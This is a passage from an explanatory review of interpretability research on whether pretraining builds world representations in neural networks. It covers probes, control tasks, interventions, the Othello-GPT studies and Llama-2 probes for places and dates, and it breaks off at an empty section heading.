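# What large-scale pretraining contributes to a model's internal world representations

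## Pretraining, internal representations and how they are tested

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a modern AI model. A neural network starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. During pretraining, it learns to predict a large body of data, usually text, before its developers train it for any particular task. The result is a base model. Developers then put most base models through post-training, which includes all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model keeps learning from a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts.

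Researchers dispute what a network picks up about the world during pretraining. Text describes places, people, games and falling objects, and a network that predicts text well might do so because its internal numbers have come to mirror some of that structure. A world representation, in this sense, is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to the state or structure of what the data describe, such as a board position or a map. The idea is older than the technology. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. (The phrase "world model" also names video and robotics simulators that predict the next state of an environment from its present state and an action, a separate use that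 Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, sets out formally.)

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training nudges the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Write xₜ for the token at position t, x₍<ₜ₎ for everything before it and θ for the weights. Training then maximises

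J(θ) = average over texts of Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎),

which is the form in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and treat each word as one token. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after the first five words, that position adds log 0.8, or about −0.22, to the sum. If it gives "Paris" only 0.01, the position adds about −4.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position.

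Most current language models are transformers, a network design that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave what has become a standard way to picture this. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's own vector, and every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. After ℓ layers the stream is therefore a plain sum:

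h⁽ℓ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ.

Attention layers copy information from one token's stream into another's. The layers between them, small networks called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, work on one position at a time. The stream does no processing, and anything a layer writes to it stays until a later layer removes it. The network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

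*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes six open models, the largest of which has 61 layers and a stream 6,144 numbers wide. A researcher can stop the computation after any layer, at any word of the input, and copy out those numbers.

### Word associations or a compact model

Some next tokens can be predicted without any representation of the world. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current one. The best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows each other token. Larger models also contain this direct path, and Elhage and colleagues give the example of it predicting "Obama" after "Barack".

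Other continuations seem to require more. Jacob Andreas of MIT opens a talk (Andreas, in *Language Models as World Models*) with a story from Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis. Janet and Penny are out buying presents for Jack. Janet proposes a top, and Penny objects that Jack already has one. Her next sentence begins "He will", and the model has to complete it. A sensible ending depends on what Jack would own after receiving the present and on what people do with a second copy of a thing, and counts of neighbouring words give little information about either.

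We cannot distinguish these two ways of succeeding by prediction error alone. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and did well on photographs like those in its training set. It had learned, among other things, that pictures containing a ruler are more likely to show a malignant lesion. A large language model can hold an enormous number of such shortcuts. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* discusses this rival account, the "bag of heuristics", as applied to Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on moves in a board game. On this account, the network holds many local rules, some of which contradict each other, but their combined output is nearly always right.

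Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by Andreas, that ranks models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table holds fixed answers to fixed queries. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, shows the planets' positions over time. Only a simulator that includes gravity can answer what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. The question of whether a network has a model of the world therefore needs to specify which part of the world, and what the model should be able to answer about it. The same network could hold something like a map of one domain and little more than a lookup table for another.

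### Three tests of increasing strength

A property of what a text describes is decodable from a network if a small separate model, called a probe, can predict it from the network's activations on items not used to fit the probe. Decodability is the weakest useful evidence that the network represents the property. It shows that the information can be recovered from the network's internal state, but not whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

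A stronger finding is that the network uses the property. To test this, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as the supposed representation predicts. If it does, this rules out the possibility that the activations contain the information but the network doesn't use it. The test doesn't show how orderly the representation is, since a collection of local rules can also drive behaviour, and the result covers only the kinds of input tested.

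The strongest of the three is that the representation carries over to new tasks or to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model learned from. A patchwork of rules tends to fail there, while a compact model of the domain should keep working. Success on one new task is only weak evidence of success on another. Failure is also ambiguous, because the representation may be missing or the new task may not use it. A related test gives the network a small new dataset to examine its inductive bias, the kind of rule it adopts when several fit the data.

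The philosophers Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream theories place on a representation: it carries information about a feature, it influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it can be wrong. Decoding tests the first condition and intervention tests the second. Neither tests the third directly, but a successful intervention comes close, because it makes the network proceed as if something false were true.

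### How a probe works

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general scheme, in which a probe maps a model's activations at layer l to some property of the input. The scheme uses a dataset of inputs for which the property's value is known. The model stays frozen, so the probe cannot change it.

In practice the researcher first gathers items whose property is known, say the names of cities with their latitudes. Each item goes through the network, and the researcher records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the name. That gives one vector hᵢ per item, with its known value yᵢ. Part of the items go aside. On the rest, the researcher fits the probe, and a common choice for a numerical property is ridge regression, which finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

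Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The product w·hᵢ is a weighted sum of the activations, so the probe is linear. The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, a regression with 6,144 inputs and fewer items than that can usually fit any labels, even meaningless ones. For a property that comes in categories, such as parts of speech, the probe is a linear classifier, which converts weighted sums into a probability for each category.

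Last comes the score on the items that were set aside. Classifiers get an accuracy. Regressions get an R², the share of the variation in the property that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the probe's estimate and ȳ the average true value. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. If the researcher tried many layers or penalties, the choice among them has to rest on other data. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a sound version of this, in which the test items serve exactly once, for the probe already selected.

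A made-up case with two activations per city and λ = 2 shows the arithmetic.

| City | Activations | True latitude | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fitted | (2, 0) | 60 | 56 |
| B, fitted | (−2, 0) | 20 | 24 |
| C, fitted | (0, 1) | 44 | 42 |
| D, fitted | (0, −1) | 36 | 38 |
| E, held out | (1, 1) | 52 | 50 |
| F, held out | (−1, 2) | 33 | 36 |
| G, held out | (0.5, −1) | 41 | 42 |

Fitting on A to D gives b = 40 and w = (8, 2). On the held-out cities, the estimates miss by 2, 3 and 1 degrees, and the squares of those errors add up to 14. Guessing the held-out average of 42 for every city would miss by 10, 9 and 1 degrees, and the squares of those errors add up to 182. So R² = 1 − 14/182, or about 0.92.

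As a side effect, ridge regression reduces the weight on information in low-variance directions by a larger proportion. With λ = 0, the weights would have been 10 and 4. The penalty cut the first by a fifth and the second by half, because the first activation varies a lot from city to city and the second varies little.

### Controls

A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, means little without a baseline. The easiest baseline is the score from always guessing the most common label. A stricter one is the same probe's score on something simpler than the network's activations, such as static word embeddings, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. If the probe scores nearly as well on these, its result on the activations may reflect word associations in the text. *World Properties without World Models*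 (2026) raises this problem for decoding results in general.

Another comparison uses a network of identical design with random weights. This is useful because probes recover significant information even from random features, as Belinkov reports. A random network still passes its input along in scrambled form, which a probe can partly unscramble.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. It assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog" always has the same arbitrary tag. Linguistic knowledge in the network can't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech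 and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, that kind of probe did slightly better when a random rule replaced the grammar.

Measuring selectivity can also reverse a conclusion based on accuracy. Part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from the first layer.

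Giving each word a random label is a suitable control for properties of words, but for other properties a researcher has to consider which shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. States from early in the chain help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers of main interest scored higher than this control.

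Limiting the size of a probe also helps prevent it from doing the work attributed to the model, though researchers disagree about such limits. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a decoder can contribute. The task was to locate each object after every sentence of simple stories in which people walk between rooms and pick things up, using activations from a frozen Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe reached 42.0% accuracy. A small neural network that predicted who was where and who held what, treating each sentence separately and combining the two predictions with a fixed rule, reached 46.2%. Adding a component that learns when to carry a state forward from one sentence to the next and when to change it raised accuracy to 98.1%, with the same activations, labels and combining rule. Because the sentences state each movement outright, a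 decoder with a memory can do much of the tracking itself, so the 98.1% does not measure how much of the tracking the language model had done.

On the other side, Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of what information is present. A network may well store a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* gives an example in which a probe with a hidden layer predicted the success of one model reasoning at length with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.5 for chance. The two camps are partly answering different questions. Large probes estimate what information is present in any form, while linear probes estimate how much of it the network could readily extract, given that a transformer's own layers begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

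### What a successful linear probe shows

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a good linear probe does not show that the network arranges its activations along the probed property, with latitude (say) as one of its main axes. They start from a known mathematical result that, with enough random features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property as closely as one likes. A high R² is therefore possible when most of the variation in the activations follows the property, but also when the property accounts for little of that variation and is one of many that can be read from a complicated, curved arrangement.

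One study reversed the usual regression, predicting a network's activations from a property instead of the property from the activations. The first test used artificial data with two known underlying quantities. A random network about 100 units wide already allowed near-perfect decoding, but its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. Networks trained to report the two quantities also allowed perfect decoding at a width of 1,024, and their reverse R² was 0.78, or 0.99 when the training penalised large weights.

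The next experiment tested pretrained image networks on 10,000 scenes in each of two drawing styles, with four people and two animals at known positions. Ridge probes were fitted on half the scenes. Pretrained DINOv3, a vision transformer, gave an average R² of 0.88 on the 12 position coordinates, and the same architecture with random weights gave 0.33. Part of that gap came from the ridge penalty, which suppresses the low-variance features of a random network. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation raised the random network's R² to 0.66, although it still did badly on the small animals. A random-weights control therefore needs as much care as the result it is used to check. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the pretrained network and 0.02 for the random one.

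The experiment also tested whether probes transfer between drawing styles. When probes were fitted on one style and scored on the other, the average correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. The pretrained network's advantage barely changed, going from 0.40 to 0.42.

Pretraining had added structure that lines up with the positions of objects, well beyond what random features give, but those positions were far from being the main axes of the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues don't think one should expect them to be, because a general-purpose network benefits from representing much more than the properties a researcher asks about. Their measures also undercount properties that a network stores in a few low-variance directions. They took their measurements on images, but say the same tests apply unchanged to language models,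 which are the subject of most claims about linear representations.

### Interventions

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a piece of information by altering it inside the network and checking whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner explain one such method, activation patching, with an example about capitals. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. Given the same prompt about Germany, the model normally answers "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, replacing one component's activations with those stored from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. Repeating this across many components shows which ones affect the answer.

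Other methods start from a probe. One is to fit a linear probe for a property, remove the direction it relies on from the activations, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe can find the property. If the model then gets worse at a task that should need the property, it was probably using it. Another is to shift the activations along the probe's direction. In the made-up example above, adding (4, 1) to a city's activations raises the probe's estimate by 8 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 34 degrees. If the network relied on that direction, its later text about the city should suit a place much farther north. Only this predicted change would count as evidence, since almost any large disturbance can garble an answer.

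Properties that pass the decoding test often do poorly when tested by intervention. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers four models and relations between a thing and the wider category it belongs to. The relations were linearly decodable in all four models, with accuracy between roughly 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the subject. The causal effect of the same directions varied much more, and in Qwen3 14B it was often low even where decoding was reasonable. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that suggests one way this can happen. They trained models on data in which a property never varied, which made it useless for the task, yet probes could still recover it. However, a weak intervention effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the property, because it may use it through a direction other than the one the probe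 found.

A probe's accuracy can even transfer to a new domain when the causal effect of the direction it decodes does not. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines an "authority" direction related to whether a model answers from its prompt or from what it learned in training. The direction was decodable across questions about countries and US states, but transferring it from one set of questions to the other had no meaningful effect on the model's choice. After a further correction for differences in the prompts, the estimates were −0.038 and −0.049. Anyone who says that a representation "generalises" should therefore specify whether they mean the probe's accuracy or the causal effect.

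### Amount, breadth and order

The phrase "large-scale pretraining" refers to the amount of data, its breadth, and the fact that it comes before everything else, and these can vary independently. Othello-GPT was trained on a great many games and nothing else, so it had a large amount of data without breadth. The random-weights control is useful, but it removes all three at once. When a pretrained network beats a random one, we learn that training made the difference, but not which aspect of training did. To isolate breadth, researchers could compare a broadly trained network with one trained on as much data from the domain alone. To isolate order, they could train networks on the same data in different sequences, or mixed together from the start.

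Current practice complicates the last comparison. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lays out the textbook sequence of pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team used a different order for the largest *K2-Horizon* model. They first pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. In a "mid-training" stage, they continued with the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were more carefully chosen and included records of AI agents at work. They then trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and did the final supervised fine-tuning after that. The released pretraining data also include task-like material, such as worked mathematics, planning and instruction-following examples, much of it synthetic.

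Mid-training is now common in coding models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) measures its effect by comparing two models that received identical fine-tuning, one of which was first mid-trained on 500 billion tokens. The mid-trained model scored 3.8, 7.0 and 3.5 points higher on three versions of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Because the other model skipped those tokens, it saw less data overall and less of the relevant kind, so the gain can't be attributed to the order of training.

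## Othello: a board learned from moves alone

The most studied case of a world representation comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves to predict the next move in games of Othello. They gave it no picture of the board and no rules. The "world" behind the lists is an 8×8 grid of discs. A short program can work out the true state of that grid after any move, so researchers can check exactly what the network has captured.

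### The game, the tokens and the data

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken line, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn.

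Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it is one of the centre four or has already appeared in the list of moves. Colour is much harder to work out, because a disc can change colour many times, and its present colour depends on the order of the moves and on the surrounding discs at each move.

Nobody plays on the centre squares, which leaves 60 possible moves and a vocabulary of 60 tokens. The tokens are arbitrary numbers, such as 4 for A4 and 58 for H6. Nothing in the input shows that C4 lies next to B4. The network has eight layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide, and it started training with random weights.

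Li and colleagues used two sets of games. The championship set had about 140,000 games between strong human players, and they used four fifths of these for training. The synthetic set had 20 million training games of random legal moves. A network trained on random moves has no strategy to learn, so its best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

After training on synthetic games, the network made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time on held-out games. The rate was 5.17% after training on championship games and 93.29% with no training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5 from the synthetic training set and retrained the network. C5 is one of four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The retrained network made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never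 seen, so it can't have been looking up stored games.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at layer 7, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights.

The random network's 26.2% error rate is almost exactly what a probe would get if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random. After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty, which averages about 47% of the board over a whole game. The probe would be wrong on half of the remaining 53%, or about 26.5%. The random network's activations apparently preserve which squares players have used and almost nothing about who owns them now. So most of the improvement from 26.2% to 1.7% is in identifying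 colour, which requires keeping track of flips.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe's hidden layer might still be computing the colours itself. The random-weights result is some evidence against this, since the same probe could not work out the colours from an untrained network's scrambled record of the same moves. But a trained network might unscramble the record without representing the board, leaving the probe to compute the colours, so editing the activations is a better test.

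### Flipping one disc

In one of the examples in *Emergent World Representations*, the aim is to turn the disc on E6 from white to black inside the network, while the list of moves stays the same. The network processes the game up to the current move, and the researchers stop it at a middle layer. They take the activations x at the last move and compare the probe's reading of the board with the board they want, B′, in which only E6 differs. Then they adjust the activations by small steps:

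x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α is the step size. This is the usual method of training a network, but here the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change. Once the probe reads E6 as black, the computation continues.

Editing a single layer is usually not enough, because the next layer also draws on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In another example, the layer after the edit restored the original colour of the disc on C4. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every later layer, and after a few repetitions the later layers stopped restoring the original colour.

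The rules of Othello tell us what such an edit should do. Suppose it is black's turn, D6 is black, E6 is white and F6 is empty. Black can play F6 because this traps E6. If the edit turns E6 black, F6 no longer traps anything on that line, so it should lose its probability unless another line makes it legal. Moves that become legal should gain probability. For example, if E7 is white and E8 is empty, black can now play E8, which traps E7 between E8 and the new black disc on E6.

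Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such edits on boards that can occur in play. They took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves missed. Editing reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more informative because no training game could have shown the network which moves are legal on those boards, so it had to derive them from the edited state.

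The network trained on championship games represented the board less accurately than the one trained on synthetic games, with a probe error of 9.4% at best. Li and colleagues also edited squares in each network's board representation, one at a time, to see which ones affected a predicted move. The synthetic network's predictions depended mainly on the discs that made the move legal. The championship network's predictions also depended on many other discs, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

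### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. They probed the same network, trained on synthetic games, for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

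| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own copy of the network and found nearly the same contrast, 75.8% against 99.5%. (The random-weights baseline is less settled. Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% for it, which is worse than always answering "empty", so their probe probably fitted the random network poorly.)

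The labels matter because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product m × s is then +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Suppose the network stores m and s, and a linear probe tries to recover the colour from a weighted sum a·m + b·s + k, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding them gives k > 0. The two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which gives k < 0. No weights satisfy all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why it succeeded where the linear probe failed.

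The labels "mine" and "yours" also fit the task better. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents discs relative to the current player can use one set of rules on every turn, instead of the two it would need with black and white. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) that attend to every other move, and so collect only one player's moves. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable, even when the network represents a closely related one simply.

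With the right labels, the edit becomes a single addition:

x′ = x + α·p_d,

where p_d is the probe's direction for the chosen square and label d (mine, yours or empty), and α sets the strength. Nanda and colleagues added this vector at every layer. When they flipped discs, average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from the earlier, more elaborate method. When they erased discs, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. This largely answers the worry about powerful probes, because a direction from a linear probe is enough to control the network's moves.

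Editing the board along these directions does not always change a network's moves as predicted. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, and even one with a single layer predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network (90.8%). Yet edits to that board had little of the predicted effect on its moves. A four-layer network did use its board. In the eight-layer network, edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no clear effect in the last two layers, although probes were near their most accurate there. The network had probably already used the board to compute its moves by then.

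### A board or a bag of rules

These results leave open how the network computes the board. Someone who knows Othello applies one general procedure: place the disc, look along each line, and flip what is trapped. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT instead relies on a "bag of heuristics", with each rule covering only a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Lin and colleagues' examples. A neuron in an early layer becomes active if a player has just played A4 and if B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because A4 may well have trapped discs along that line. But A4 may have been legal because of a different line, and other neurons then have to correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect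 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal.

Singh and colleagues extended this work by fitting a small decision tree, a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons the trees linked to a given pattern. On squares outside the central 4×4 area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal. The same drop occurred in 0.76% of control positions, where a different pattern made the move legal. So the network uses the rules these trees describe, but it usually has other ways to reach the same prediction.

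The evidence indicates that many of Othello-GPT's local rules compute an internal board and many others use that board to predict the next move. If the rules went directly from past moves to the next move, that would be a serious problem for the claim that the network has a world model. Singh and colleagues fitted a probe for each square after layer 5 and got 99.4% accuracy. When they removed the two directions each probe used and fitted new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than chance. The linearly readable information about a square is therefore concentrated in those two directions, and edits of the kind that Nanda and colleagues made show that the network uses it.

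The network's design also makes a collection of local rules hard to avoid. A game can last 60 moves, and the obvious procedure updates the board after each one. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to check many lines of the board at once. Even a correct parallel program for Othello would look like many small local checks if examined one unit at a time, so finding local rules isn't enough to show that the network has missed the structure of the game.

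More recent work has found regularities that a loose list of rules would not obviously produce. A linear probe for the board has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe that builds them from shared parts. It scores label c on square s as

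rₛᵀ B f_c,

where rₛ is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the label, and the matrix B is a linear function of the activations. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary one. Compressing the ordinary probe to the same size by a standard method gave only 85%. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board: about 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its real neighbours. Distances in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards. They don't claim that the network itself stores squares and labels separately.

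Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games with different rules, including a version of Othello in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes fitted on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as probes fitted on that other game. When the second game was instead ordinary Othello with the move tokens scrambled, the probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). A rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated into the best possible match. So the arrangement of the board does not depend on which token stands for which square. A bag of rules could still fill in that board, but the rules would have to share one format.

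The objection is strongest where the network seems to find legal moves without using its internal board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills, the empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked in this phase, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network has both a shortcut and a board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate doesn't reflect this weakness because it covers only top predictions.

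The training data also matter. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that a network trained on championship games can treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The network trained on synthetic games did not have these problems. An inductive bias test is still needed to find out which rule either network would adopt on a new Othello task, because the ability to predict legal moves doesn't show this.

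### Does language pretraining help?

Othello-GPT started from random weights, so it shows that a network can form a board representation without broad data, but not whether broad data would have made this easier. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Li and colleagues' games, each with and without prior pretraining on language: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For five of these models, the table gives the percentage of top predictions on synthetic games that were illegal moves. In each cell, the first number is without language pretraining and the second is with it.

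| Model | 2,000 games | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.2 / 74.4 | 26.8 / 32.4 | 13.6 / 19.9 | 10.4 / 14.1 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
| T5 | 65.8 / 69.4 | 28.7 / 36.9 | 15.7 / 32.6 | 10.1 / 13.9 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
| Llama 2 | 57.1 / 74.6 | 35.4 / 41.5 | 16.9 / 33.4 | 10.2 / 7.6 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
| Mistral | 48.2 / 33.8 | 34.4 / 30.6 | 17.7 / 18.2 | 8.3 / 7.7 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
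| Qwen2.5 | 45.9 / 46.5 | 37.8 / 39.3 | 20.1 / 23.4 | 9.2 / 10.8 | <0.1 / <0.1 |

Across all seven models and the four smaller synthetic sets, the version pretrained on language had a higher error rate than the version without pretraining in 24 of 28 comparisons. Three of the exceptions involved Mistral and the other involved Llama 2. On the championship games, pretrained models did worse in 14 of 21 comparisons, better in six and the same in one. With the full synthetic set of more than 20 million games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. A small gap remained on a harder test that required two legal moves in a row. GPT-2, for example, made errors 6.2% of the time with pretraining and 5.2% without it.

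Some of the differences between individual entries are probably noise. The error rate of pretrained Flan-T5 rose from 25.4% to 45.0% when the number of games went from 20,000 to 200,000, which more data should not cause. Llama 2 and Mistral are hard to compare with the other models because Yuan and Søgaard trained only small added sets of weights for them and kept the rest fixed. The experiment also measured whether the models predicted legal moves, not whether they represented the board. Yuan and Søgaard did compare internal representations and found them similar across different models, but they used only versions without language pretraining.

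Even so, the number of games mattered far more than language pretraining did. Error rates ranged from 34% to 77% with 2,000 synthetic games and fell below 0.1% with the full set, whatever the model had learned before. Probe error on Othello-GPT was also lower with more games, at 9.4% after training on the championship games and 1.7% after training on the much larger synthetic set, though the two sets also differ in how the players chose their moves. A good board representation seems to need ample data about Othello, and broad data did not help to form one. However, ordinary text contains much more about where cities are than about Othello, and probably includes few lists of Othello moves, so this only tests broad data that has little to do with the domain.

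## Places and dates in Llama-2

Othello-GPT was trained on a single board game. For models pretrained on broad data, the best-known claim of an internal world representation comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which reports a world map and a historical timeline inside Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. The result is early, and the models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, less than a seventh as many as were used to train the largest K2-Horizon model.

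### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates. The world list, which includes Los Angeles, St. Peter's Basilica and the Caspian Sea, leaves out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. They fitted ridge probes to the base models' residual streams after every layer, at the last token of each name. The last three columns give R² at 60% of the way through each model, by number of parameters.

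| List | Names | Property | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | coordinates | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | coordinates | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
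| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Adding a hidden layer to the probe never raised R² by more than 0.02, so a weighted sum recovers nearly everything the larger probe does. Accuracy was lowest on the New York list, probably because few texts mention most of the city's schools and housing projects.

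Probes on Pythia, another family of open models, did much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Their explanation is plausible because the largest Pythia model they tested is nearly the same size as the smallest Llama-2, but the two families were also trained on different texts.

### Rephrased prompts and missing countries

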